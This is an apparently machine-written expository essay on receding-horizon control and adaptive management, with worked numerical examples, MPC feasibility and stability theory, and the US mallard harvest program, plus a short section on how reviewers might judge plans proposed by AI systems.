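# Adaptive management and receding-horizon replanning: acting well when long-range prediction fails

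## Plans, policies and the limits of prediction

Adaptive management is a way of managing a fishery, a river or a wildlife refuge when nobody is sure how it works. Managers state their rival models of the system, act, monitor what happens, and revise both the models and the actions. Receding-horizon control applies a similar idea to machines. A controller plans some distance ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. Engineers mostly call it model predictive control, and chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s.

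Both methods exist because forecast errors add up, and in many systems also grow, so a plan for the whole period can be useless long before the period ends. Ecologists and engineers responded by relying less on the long forecast and more on frequent correction.

This creates a problem for the *reviewer*, the person or body that must approve the work beforehand. The reviewer normally receives a list of steps from the *planner*, which proposes the actions and may be an agency, a controller or an AI system. But a planner that expects to correct its course does not expect to follow the list to the end, so it is unclear what the reviewer's approval covers.

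### Trajectories and policies

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has precise terms for the parts of this problem. The *state* is the set of numbers describing a system at one moment that matter for its future, such as the tonnes of fish in a bay or the position and speed of a car. A *disturbance* is an influence that the planner neither chooses nor foresees exactly, such as a gust of wind or a poor spawning year. An *observation* is what the planner measures, which may be the state itself or a noisy indication of it. The *horizon* is how far ahead the planner predicts when it chooses its next action.

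The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates most of this with a man's supply of breakfast cereal. Tomorrow's stock equals today's stock, plus what he buys, minus what he eats. The stock is the state, the purchase is the action, and his appetite, which varies from day to day, is the disturbance.

We can describe how he will shop with either a trajectory or a policy. A *trajectory* is a fixed sequence of actions, together with the states it should produce, written before anyone acts. For example, he will buy one box on Monday and another on Friday, and the cupboard will never be empty. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take for each observation, or for each history of observations, such as buying a box whenever fewer than two breakfasts remain. The policy alone doesn't determine which days he will shop, because that depends on how hungry he turns out to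 be.

Without disturbances, the choice between a fixed plan and a policy hardly matters. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, describes a material that passes through a row of ovens, where its temperature on leaving each oven is a weighted average of its temperature on entering and the heat applied. The starting temperature and the list of heat settings determine every later temperature exactly, so a good list is as good as any rule for choosing the settings. When there are random disturbances, a policy can use information that did not exist when the planner wrote the list. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010), which studies how to keep a system within set limits under random shocks, calls actions that depend on time alone "no longer relevant".

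A contingency plan lies between a trajectory and a policy. It is a main sequence of actions with a few named exceptions, such as using a second harbour if a storm closes the first. This is a form of feedback, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of. In any other case, the planner either returns to the main sequence or improvises. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of steps. If each step can turn out in three ways, ten steps have 59,049 possible histories, and a plan with five exceptions has no specific instructions for nearly all of them. A policy specifies an action for every history, though the action may be a bad one.

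The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formalized this point as the law of requisite variety. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) explains that a regulator that always responds in the same way leaves outcomes at least as varied as the disturbances, while a perfect regulator has a counteraction for each disturbance. A plan with only a few contingencies can therefore counter only a few disturbances.

### A quantity that grows by 20% a step

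The difference is easiest to see in numbers. Let x be the gap between some quantity and its target, and suppose the gap grows by 20% each step if nobody interferes. The planner can add or remove an amount u, and a random shock w also arrives. The shocks average zero, have a variance of 1 and do not depend on one another:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical miss.

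Say the gap starts at 10. The obvious fixed plan is to remove 12 straight away and then do nothing, since 1.2 × 10 − 12 = 0. On paper this looks perfect: the forecast gap is zero at every later step. The trouble is that each shock stays in the system and grows. A shock of 1 in the first step still contributes about 5.2 to the gap after ten steps, and about 32 after twenty. The variances of all the shocks add up to

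1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.44ⁿ − 1) / 0.44

which is about 85 after 10 steps and about 3,340 after 20. The standard deviations are about 9 and 58. So the plan still forecasts a gap of zero at step 20, but a typical miss is by then almost six times the gap the planner set out to close. Rewriting the list does not help. Actions chosen in advance are constants, and constants move the average outcome without narrowing the spread around it.

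With the policy u = −1.2x instead, the equation becomes x(t+1) = w(t). The correction cancels the growth, so only the latest shock remains, and the variance of the gap is 1 after ten steps, after twenty and after a thousand.

The first action is again a removal of 12, so a reviewer who looked only at the first step would see no difference. Each later action is −1.2 times the most recent shock, with a variance of 1.44. Nobody can write down the tenth action at the start, because the shock it depends on has not happened yet.

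Planners can also correct less forcefully. In *Path Planning Games* (2019) the action is the planned action plus a gain K times the difference between the observed and the predicted state. (A written trajectory with a correction rule attached is therefore already a policy.) K = 0 gives back the fixed plan, and other values give a range of compromises in the same example:

| Gain K | Variance of the gap, step 10 | Variance of the gap, step 20 | Variance of the action, step 20 |
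|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed plan) | 85 | 3,340 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 0.8 |
| −0.37 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| −1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |

At a gain of −0.2, the correction only cancels the growth, so the shocks accumulate. A gain of about −0.37 holds the variance of the gap steady with the least variable actions of any rule of this form. The planner can choose to some extent how unpredictable to be, but it cannot be completely predictable if the gap is to stay bounded.

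### Where the uncertainty goes

The shocks still occur, but the policy has moved their effect from the outcome to the actions, so a reviewer may know quite well where the system will be in twenty steps without knowing what the planner will do to keep it there. People who run chemical plants treat this as routine and call it the transfer of variability. Control Global's *When is Reducing Variability Wrong?* says that an engineer steadies the controlled variable by transferring as much of its variability as possible to the variable the controller adjusts, typically a valve or a flow.

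Transferring uncertainty into the actions can cause problems when those actions have limits. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Optimal Linear Feedback for Mobile Robots* (2024), a robot moves among people and corrects for their unpredictable motion. The correction makes the robot's own velocity uncertain, which can make a constraint on its plan hard to satisfy, so the method needs another feedback term to steady the velocity.

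No planner can make both its actions and their outcomes predictable when the actions have to cancel unpredictable shocks, because actions that could be listed in full beforehand carry no information about those shocks. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that the information the actions carry about the states limits how far feedback can lower the expected cost below that of the best fixed plan. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, reach a similar limit through thermodynamics. They show that each bit a controller gathers about a system can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what control without observation could remove.

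In exchange, the planner needs much less foresight. Murrill, in *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory*, a textbook for plant engineers, points out that the designer of a feedback loop need not know which disturbances will come. Even the model can be fairly wrong. If the true growth is 30% a step but the planner still assumes 20%, the fixed plan misses by 10.6 on average after ten steps, with a variance of 274. Under the policy u = −1.2x, the average gap is practically zero by then and the variance is 1.01. This policy keeps the gap bounded for any growth factor between 0.2 and 2.2. The planner does have to know which way its actions push and roughly how hard, and the example does not show that feedback works for a planner who has that wrong.

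### What feedback assumes

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes feedback as converting some kinds of uncertainty into observable error, within the limits of sensing, actuation and bandwidth. This means the planner must be able to observe the state and change it in time.

The 20% example assumed perfect measurement. If each measurement carries an independent error of variance 1, the policy reacts to the errors as well as to the shocks, and the variance of the gap rises from 1 to 2.44. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, lists the sensor noise that feedback brings into a system among its drawbacks. Infrequent measurement increases the variance more. If a planner measures only every fifth step and does nothing in between, the variance climbs to about 11.8 before the next measurement. Measuring infrequently may still be sensible, because observations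 can take considerable resources. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* presents an algorithm that learns when to act for several steps without observing because the benefit of another observation would not justify the resources it takes.

The assumption easiest to forget on paper is that the planner has enough authority to correct the gap. If it can add or remove at most 1 per step, it can outweigh the gap's growth only while the gap is below 5. Above 5, the gap grows by more than 1 per step, and only a lucky shock can bring it back, even if the rule is unchanged and the measurements are perfect. An agency that can detect a collapsing fish stock but cannot close the fishery until next year is in much the same position. The delay is a further problem, because a late correction can make things worse if the system has already changed direction.

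### Why this matters for plans by AI systems

A person reviewing an AI system's plan usually sees a trajectory, the list of steps the system proposes to take. If the system will revise its plan as it observes results, the list is a forecast of its behaviour and may be a poor one after the first few steps. A reviewer who treats the list as a commitment may approve steps the system never takes and not review the ones it takes instead.

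The opposite mistake is to judge the plan as though nobody would correct it. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026), forecasts for a vehicle ignored the vehicle's own replanning. They therefore overstated the uncertainty at the end of each path, enough to rule out high speeds and tight spaces. The paper corrects for this by adding hand-tuned feedback to the forecast, which it presents as a heuristic rather than a true estimate. A reviewer who compounds the chance of error at each step of an AI plan, without allowing for recovery, may reject good plans for the same reason.

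There is another reason to expect reviewers to learn less from lists of steps as planners improve. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, holds that in a sufficiently complicated domain a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue. According to Arbital, it follows that whoever approves the design of a more capable successor must do so without knowing its exact actions. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* adds, more hopefully, that Deep Blue's programmers could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

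The same entry imagines a player called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities that an onlooker would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The onlooker has identical expectations about each player's next move, but completely different expectations about how the game will end. In the 20% example, we can similarly keep the policy's first action and replace every later one with a random draw from the same distribution. The two lists of actions look alike statistically, but the variance of the gap after ten steps is now about 169, twice what the fixed plan gives. All the policy's value came from matching actions to states, which a list of actions does not show.

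The analogy with chess has limits, however. In the 20% example, the actions are unpredictable only because the shocks are. A reviewer who could see the current state would know the next action exactly, since the rule is one short line. A weaker chess player, by contrast, can see the board and still not know what Deep Blue will do. The programmers were confident about the result because they knew the machine was searching for wins. The reviewer of an AI system's plan may have no comparable statement of how the system will respond to what it sees, or no good reason to believe the statement provided.

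The case for looking past the trajectory is fairly strong, but it is much less clear that reviewers can look at the policy instead. A person can at least read a trajectory from top to bottom. It remains an open question whether people who review plans made by AI systems should judge the feedback policy rather than the sequence of steps, how much testing and monitoring that would require, and how much control over particular actions they would lose.

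## Receding-horizon control: plan ahead, act once, plan again

A receding-horizon controller computes a new trajectory at every step but uses only its first action, so it has both a plan and a policy. We can compare the two number by number in a small example.

### The algorithm

Each pass through the loop has five steps:

1. Measure the current state, or estimate it from the available sensors.
2. Use a model to predict how the state would change under different sequences of actions, up to N steps ahead.
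3. Find the sequence with the lowest predicted cost among those that respect every limit on actions and states.
4. Apply the first action of that sequence.
5. Go back to step 1, with the end of the horizon moved one step further into the future.

Steps 2 and 3 form one optimisation problem. In notation close to that of Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, the controller chooses u(0), …, u(N−1) to minimise

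ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

subject to

- x(0) = the measured state
- x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)) for each step j
- u(j) in U and x(j) in X for each step j
- x(N) in X′

Here f is the model. For a heated tank, the stage cost ℓ might add up how far the temperature is from its target and how much energy the heater uses. U and X contain the allowed actions and states, such as the heater's power range and the temperatures the tank can withstand. V is a *terminal cost*, which scores the state in which the plan ends, and X′ is the *terminal constraint*, the set of states in which the plan must end. Some controllers leave out both V and X′.

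N is the prediction horizon. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against confusing it with the control horizon, which is the number of future actions the optimiser can choose separately. A controller might predict 50 steps but choose only ten different actions, to keep the calculation small. The number of actions the controller carries out before it measures again is separate from both horizons, and in the basic loop it is one. If the task has a fixed deadline, the prediction horizon may shrink as the deadline approaches instead of moving forward at a fixed length.

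Grüne traces the idea to a 1963 paper by A. Propoi. Computers were then too slow for it to have much effect. It took hold in the 1970s in the process industries, where plants change slowly enough for a computer to finish the calculation in time. Jacques Richalet and his colleagues published an industrial version in 1978, and Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker of Shell published another in 1980. By about 2000, process plants had more than 2,000 installations. Faster computers and algorithms have since brought the method to cars, robots and power electronics, and Grüne counts it among the most popular modern control methods in industry.

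### The policy nobody wrote down

Take again the gap that grows by 20% a step, and leave shocks out of the model:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Each step adds a penalty of x² for the gap and u² for the effort of closing it. The plan covers two steps and adds another x² for the gap that remains at the end.

We can solve this backwards. Suppose the gap is y when only one action is left. The planner minimises u² + (1.2y + u)², which gives u = −0.6y and a cost of 0.72y². Adding the y² for the gap itself brings the total cost to 1.72y². The first action therefore minimises u² + 1.72(1.2x + u)², which gives u = −0.759x.

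If the gap starts at 1, the plan is to apply −0.759 and then −0.265, with a predicted gap of 0.441 after the first action. If a shock of +0.3 arrives during the first step, the gap is 0.741 instead. The controller measures it, solves the two-step problem again and applies −0.562, more than twice the planned −0.265. This leaves a gap of 0.327 after the second action, whereas following the original plan would have left 0.625.

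The shock explains only part of the change. Without it, the replanned action would have been −0.335 instead of the planned −0.265. The second action was the last in the original plan, so the planner gave little weight to what came after it. By the time the controller reaches that action, the horizon has moved forward to include another step. The moving horizon accounts for about 0.07 of the change and the shock for about 0.23. A receding-horizon controller can therefore depart from its own plan even when every prediction is correct.

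The controller follows the rule u = −0.759x, although the designer never specified it. The designer supplied a model, a cost function, some limits and a horizon, and the rule results from solving the problem at each state and keeping only the first action. *On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (2025) describes MPC as a way to approximate an optimal feedback control by solving a series of open-loop problems, whose solutions are fixed sequences of actions.

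In a small problem we can still write the rule out. If no action may exceed 0.5 in size, the controller applies −0.759x for gaps up to about 0.66 and an action of size 0.5 for larger ones. The rule has three pieces because large positive and large negative gaps need actions in opposite directions. Engineers sometimes compute such a map in advance and store it, which is called explicit MPC. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so for most large systems the policy exists only as a procedure for calculating the next action.

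The end of a plan can be particularly misleading. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) models a government that balances infections against economic losses, and computes plans of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days from the same starting point. The longer plans hold restrictions at the same level for most of their length. Near its last day, each plan reopens the economy too early, which the paper calls a "greedy exit", because the optimiser doesn't count infections after that day. A controller that replans with a long enough horizon (at least 35 days in this model) never carries out this reopening, because it uses only the beginning of each plan. A reviewer who received the 90-day plan might therefore object to a reopening that the controller would not carry out.

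### How much foresight the planner needs

The coefficient of 0.759 belongs to a two-step horizon. The same backward calculation gives the coefficient for other horizons, and if we then let random shocks of variance 1 arrive at every step, we can work out what each rule costs in the long run:

| Steps of lookahead | Coefficient | Average cost per step | Excess over the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
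| 1 | 0.600 | 2.125 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.759 | 1.957 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.788 | 1.952 | 0.006% |
| Endless | 0.794 | 1.952 | 0 |

Planning three steps ahead works nearly as well as planning infinitely many. Under the best rule, 0.406 of any gap remains after each step (1.2 − 0.794). An error in the final state's assumed value affects today's action only through the part of the gap that remains at the end of the plan. Because the costs are squares, each extra step of lookahead multiplies the error in the coefficient by about 0.406², or 0.165.

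The terminal cost also helps. Without it, a one-step planner would do nothing and let the gap keep growing, because its only action affects a gap that it doesn't count. If we raise the terminal cost from x² to 1.952x², which is the exact cost of a gap of x over an endless future, one step of lookahead gives the best rule. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, note that the method is always optimal when the terminal cost equals the exact future cost. However, a designer who knew that cost would already have solved the problem. For a class of stabilisation problems, they show that an approximate terminal cost leaves an error that shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

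Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, studied how much a controller gains from another kind of foresight, knowing the next k shocks before they arrive. They measured *dynamic regret*, the extra cost compared with a planner that knew every shock from the start. The gain from one more prediction shrinks exponentially with the number the controller already has. In the 20% example, their formula gives an average cost per step of 1.95 with no predictions, 0.66 with one, 0.45 with two, 0.41 with three and 0.406 with the entire future known.

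Their formula for the best action shows why. The controller should offset 0.66 of the shock about to arrive, 0.27 of the one after that and 0.11 of the next. It has little reason to react to a distant shock now, because it will have more chances to prepare later. Yu and colleagues also proved that for a job of T steps, total regret stays below a constant if the number of predictions grows in proportion to the logarithm of T. In the example, a job ten times as long needs only about 1.3 more predictions. The result holds even if an adversary picks the shocks from a bounded range.

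I find this the best available argument that acting well doesn't require seeing far, but it rests on strong assumptions.

The dynamics are linear and never change, the costs are quadratic, the predictions are exact, and nothing limits the actions or the states. Later work has relaxed these assumptions one or two at a time.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, allowed the dynamics and costs to change over time. They proved that if something about the problem changes at one moment, the best plan h steps away changes by at most a constant times λʰ, where λ is below 1. The proof groups the steps into blocks long enough for the planner to reach any state from any other. Each block then interacts directly only with its neighbours, so the effect of a change has to pass through every block in between and weakens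 each time. Planning only k steps ahead therefore produces a regret of order λᵏT over T steps.

This still requires exact predictions and no limits on actions or states. The costs must curve upwards enough to penalise every deviation, and the planner must be able to steer the system anywhere within a fixed number of steps with bounded effort. Exponential decay can also be slow. If the ratio of cost constants in the formula for λ is 100 and it takes three steps to reach an arbitrary state, λ is about 0.972, and the window has to grow by about 25 steps to halve the bound. *Diffusing-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2020), which proves a similar decay, points out that in many applications the decay rate gets worse as the horizon grows, unless certain properties of the problem stay within fixed bounds.

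More recent papers extend the result. Pai, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding*, show that regret decays exponentially with the horizon for some nonlinear systems when the controller uses recorded data in place of the system's unknown equations. These systems belong to a fairly special class that becomes exactly linear when one adds suitable variables, such as the square of a state. *Towards turnpike-based performance analysis of risk-averse stochastic predictive control* (2025) finds in a numerical example that longer horizons also improve a risk-averse planner's average performance.

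### When the forecasts are wrong

Forecast errors matter most when they are about the near future. In *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived a bound in which an error in the forecast for τ steps ahead has a weight of λ to the power τ, which shrinks as τ grows. The bound holds however bad the forecasts of the shocks are, though it may become too large to be useful. Errors about the dynamics have to be small, because a controller that is badly wrong about how the system responds may not be able to stabilise it.

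*Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (Nguyen, 2025) tested these predictions in simulation, with horizons of 10%, 50% and 100% of the job's length and seven levels of forecast error. When only the forecasts of the shocks were wrong, regret grew more slowly than the length of the job at every horizon and error level. When everything in the model was wrong, this happened only with small errors and a long enough horizon. The shortest horizon also produced a temporary spike in regret, which Nguyen tentatively attributes to a terminal cost based only on the next target. The experiment used a single two-dimensional system without constraints, so it is more a consistency check than a test of the worst case that the theorem covers.

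Using more forecasts is not always better. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) considers forecasts that get worse with distance. Each additional forecast gives the controller more information but also adds error. For a system with a single state variable, the paper finds how many forecasts to use for the best performance guarantee. In the 20% example, the controller should ignore forecasts once their error passes about 0.42 on the paper's scale. In *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025), the performance of ordinary MPC falls steeply as its forecasts get worse, while a fixed feedback rule that ignores them is unaffected. The paper proposes a controller that learns how much to rely on its forecasts.

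A longer horizon can also make the optimisation harder, because each extra step adds another action to choose. *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests controllers that search for a plan by random sampling, which can miss a good plan even if one exists. On a robot-arm task, two of the three methods achieved their lowest cost with the shortest horizon tested. On a navigation task, the third method succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials with a horizon of 120 steps.

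A model used for planning needs to be accurate about the plans under consideration, especially the one that looks best, rather than accurate on average. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that if a planner's estimate of a plan's cost is never wrong by more than g, the plan it picks costs at most 2g more than the best one. In the worst case, the planner overestimates the cost of the best plan by g and underestimates the cost of the one it chooses by g. A model that predicts ordinary data very well can still be badly wrong about an unusual plan that looks attractive.

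Conversely, a wrong model can produce the right policy, so inspecting the model alone is not enough to judge what the controller will do. In the 20% example, a one-step planner whose model has the gap growing by only 10%, but which puts a weight of 2.59 on the final gap, follows exactly the best rule of −0.794x. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) cites more general results in which designers adjust the stage cost to make up for the model's errors.

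### Where a short horizon fails

The results above concern cost. But some mistakes cannot be corrected later, and a planner with a short horizon may not notice them in time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Its planner has a two-second horizon, replans every half second and is set to maintain the car's speed where possible. The only safety constraint is that the car must not pass the obstacle's position within the horizon.

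At 40 m, holding the speed for two seconds takes the car exactly to the obstacle, so the plan is admissible and the car doesn't brake. Half a second later, 30 m are left and a collision is unavoidable. But the planner still finds an admissible plan, because two seconds of full braking cover 30 m. The plan ends with the car touching the obstacle at 10 m/s, and what happens next is outside the horizon. After another half second of full braking, the car is moving at 17.5 m/s with 20.6 m left. Even full braking would now cover 25 m in two seconds, so the planner first fails to find an admissible plan one second after the last moment at which the car could have stopped.

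Every plan up to that point satisfied the constraint, so checking the plans one at a time would not have revealed the problem. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* says the horizon should capture the important consequences of the first action. Here that takes four seconds, the time the car needs to stop, and at 30 m/s it takes six. The theorems about exponential decay do not rule out this failure. The earlier ones assume no limits on actions, and Lin and colleagues state that their 2022 bound for systems with constraints covers the cost of MPC but not whether an admissible plan will still exist.

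### Terminal constraints and recursive feasibility

Designers can repair the two-second planner without lengthening its horizon by adding a terminal constraint, which requires the car to end each plan going slowly enough to stop in the distance that remains. If v is the speed and d the distance to the obstacle at the end of the plan, this means v² ≤ 10d. At 30 m, no plan satisfies the constraint, because even with full braking the car reaches the obstacle at 10 m/s. But a car that used this planner from the start would never be in that position. At 40 m, only full braking satisfies the constraint, so the car brakes and stops in time.

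Designers want *recursive feasibility*, which means that if an admissible plan exists now, one will still exist at every later replanning. The usual proof constructs the next plan from the current one by removing the first action, which the car has just carried out, and adding another half second of full braking at the end. The part kept from the current plan was already admissible. The new ending is admissible because a car that can stop in time can still do so after half a second of full braking. The planner may find a better plan, but it always has this one available.

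The proof requires every state in the terminal set to have an allowed action that keeps the system inside the set. Grüne calls such a set viable. The original constraint, that the car must not be past the obstacle, does not define a viable set, because it allows a car to be one metre away at 20 m/s, too close to stop in time. Designers could in principle avoid a terminal constraint by making the whole set of allowed states viable, but Grüne notes that viability is generally very difficult to check, and that constructing a viable set is harder still.

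The simplest terminal set is a single resting point. For the car, this means each plan must end at a standstill, which limits a two-second planner to 10 m/s even on an empty road. The looser condition allows any speed from which the car can stop in time. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations, where replacing a terminal point with a terminal set helps most when the horizon is short. A controller with little time to reach an exact point may have to act aggressively. With a longer horizon, the difference between the two conditions should disappear.

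### Why the system settles down

Recursive feasibility ensures that the controller always has a plan, but not that it ever reaches its target. A controller could in theory keep postponing the work, because each new plan may schedule it for later. According to Grüne, *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) probably gave the first systematic account of the conditions that rule this out.

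The argument uses the leftover plan again. Let W(x) be the cost of the best plan from state x. After the controller applies the first action, the rest of the plan costs W(x) minus the stage cost just paid. Extending the plan by one step adds another stage cost and replaces the old terminal cost with a new one. Suppose the designer has chosen the terminal cost so that, inside the terminal set, some allowed action lowers it by at least the stage cost of that action. Then the extension adds nothing to the total, and the best new plan can only be cheaper than the extended one. Therefore

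W(next state) ≤ W(x) − stage cost just paid

W can never fall below zero, so the stage costs must eventually shrink towards zero, which happens only if the state approaches the target. Mathematicians call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function. Adding up the inequality over all steps also shows that the total cost will never exceed the starting value of W, which is the cost of the first plan, even though the controller won't follow that plan.

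The limit depends on the terminal cost. In the 20% example, the terminal cost of x² is too small to meet the condition. Starting from a gap of 1, the two-step plan has a forecast total cost of 1.911, but the controller's actual cost is 1.957. With a terminal cost of 2x², which meets the condition, the forecast is 1.954 and the actual cost is 1.952. The condition is sufficient for closing the gap but not necessary, since the gap closes in both cases.

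Controllers without a terminal cost or constraint can also be stable if the horizon is long enough. Grüne gives a formula for how long, based on how the cost of the best plan grows with its length. For the 20% example with a two-step horizon and no terminal cost, the formula guarantees stability and a total cost of at most 2.08 times the best possible. The actual cost is about 9% above the best possible. Such guarantees can be very cautious, and a designer who relied on the formula alone would choose a longer horizon than necessary. Readers who want the full theory can start with the textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2022).

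### Planning for disturbances

The arguments so far depend on the model being right. A single unexpected shock can push the system out of the states for which the leftover plan works, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Robust MPC restores it for any disturbance within a stated bound.

A common version is *tube MPC*. The planner computes a central trajectory as if there were no shocks and adds a feedback rule that pulls the system back towards it. In the 20% example, suppose no shock is larger than 0.3 and the correction is −0.794 times the deviation from the central trajectory. Each step then leaves 0.406 of the old deviation and adds at most 0.3, so the system stays inside a tube that extends 0.3 / (1 − 0.406), or about 0.51, on either side of the central trajectory.

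To be safe, the planner tightens its limits by the width of the tube. If the gap must stay below 2, the central trajectory has to stay below about 1.49. If actions cannot exceed 1, the plan can use only about 0.6, because corrections may require the other 0.4. These tighter limits restrict the plan substantially, but without feedback the deviation could reach 7.8 after ten steps.

Other robust versions optimise against the worst possible sequence of shocks, or plan over a tree of scenarios with a different response on each branch. A scenario tree accounts for what the planner will learn along the way, so the plan can be less cautious. But the tree grows exponentially with the horizon.

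For a reviewer, a tube is in some ways more useful than either a bare trajectory or a bare rule, because it specifies where the system will go, how far it may stray and how much the actions may differ from the plan. All of this depends on the bound being true. If the car's designers assume that the brakes will always achieve at least 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40, and it will brake earlier than necessary on a dry road. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², it would need 200 m, and a car with a planner designed for 4 m/s² would hit the obstacle, because the proof of safety relied on that assumption.

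## Adaptive management: act, monitor, revise

A receding-horizon controller corrects its plan at every step but usually keeps the same model. People who manage wild populations often don't know which model is right. Two biologists may agree on how many ducks there are this spring but disagree about whether a longer hunting season would leave fewer next spring. In adaptive management, managers therefore use the result of each decision to revise their beliefs about the system as well as their plan.

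### A reply to the one-off forecast

Nichols, Kendall and Boomer (2019), in *Accumulating evidence in ecology*, trace the approach to fisheries and wildlife science in the mid-1970s. The fisheries scientists Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn treated fishing as a problem of adaptive control, in which managers must set catches while still learning how the stock responds. The ecologist C. S. Holling extended the idea to environmental policy in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Walters developed the theory further in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

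Holling was arguing against the way governments then practised environmental impact assessment. Since 1970, US law had required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead with it. Experts made one forecast, the agency made its decision, and often nobody checked later whether the forecast was right. Researchers who finish their study before a dam is built cannot observe how it affects the river. Holling and his colleagues wanted managers to learn from the project itself and to expect to change it.

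The full cycle has six steps:

1. Agree on objectives that somebody can measure.
2. List the actions available.
3. Write down rival models of the system, each of which predicts the result of every action, and give each model a weight.
4. Choose the action that best meets the objectives across the weighted models, and carry it out.
5. Monitor the result.
6. Compare the result with each model's prediction, adjust the weights and return to step 4.

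Managers also occasionally need to go back to the first three steps, because the objectives have changed or none of the models is any good.

Managers usually have to simplify a great deal in step 3. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a decade-long effort on the Tallapoosa River, where a hydropower dam affects many species downstream. The managers also had to consider recreation, the dam's revenue and water temperature. To keep the calculation manageable, they modeled all this with three possible river states and four ways of releasing water.

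### How it differs from trial and error

A manager who shortens the duck-hunting season after a bad year and lengthens it after a good one is using feedback, and this may work tolerably well. But if the ducks recover after a short season, the manager can't tell whether the short season or a wet spring was responsible. Rival models make this question answerable, at least in principle, because each one predicts how many ducks there will be after a short season and a wet spring.

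The biologist Jim Nichols, speaking on the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11*, compares choosing without a model to letting a monkey flip a coin. This seems too strong. As Chapman and colleagues point out, a manager who sees a steep decline can sensibly lower the harvest without any equations, and may know things that the models leave out, such as whether a complete closure is politically possible. Nichols accepts that a model can exist only in someone's head, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a model. Adaptive management requires a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong by the next count.

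### The arithmetic of learning

Managers update the weights with Bayes' theorem. The *likelihood* of a count under a model is the probability that the model gave to that count before anyone made it. Each model's new weight is

new weight = (old weight × likelihood) / (the sum of the same product over all the models)

Suppose there are four models with equal weights, and the observed count has likelihoods of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The products add up to 0.225, and dividing each product by this sum gives the new weights:

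| Model | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight | After a second such year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The new weights can change the decision even while the manager is still unsure which model is right. Suppose a long season is worth 10 if model 1 is right and 4 if any other model is right, while a short season is worth 6 in every case. With equal weights, the long season has an expected value of 5.5, so the manager chooses the short one. After one update, the long season's expected value rises to 6.7, so the manager switches to it.

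The weights measure only how the models compare with one another, so a weight close to 1 doesn't show that a model is good. If the count had been a tenth as likely under all four models, the new weights would have been the same.

### Thirty years of mallards

The best-known case is duck hunting in the United States. After decades of argument about whether hunting reduces duck numbers, the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted adaptive management in 1995 to set the limits within which states choose their hunting seasons. It focused on the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent.

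The Service began with four models, which combined two hypotheses about death with two about reproduction. If hunting mortality is *additive*, hunters' kills come on top of natural deaths. If it is *compensatory*, natural deaths fall as hunting deaths rise, up to a point. Suppose 65% of ducks would survive a year without hunting, and hunters kill 11%. Then about 58% survive if mortality is fully additive, and still 65% if it is fully compensatory. The other two hypotheses were that reproduction falls steeply as the population grows (strong density dependence) or less steeply (weak density dependence). The model with additive mortality and weak density dependence calls for the most caution, because the population recovers slowly from a heavy harvest.

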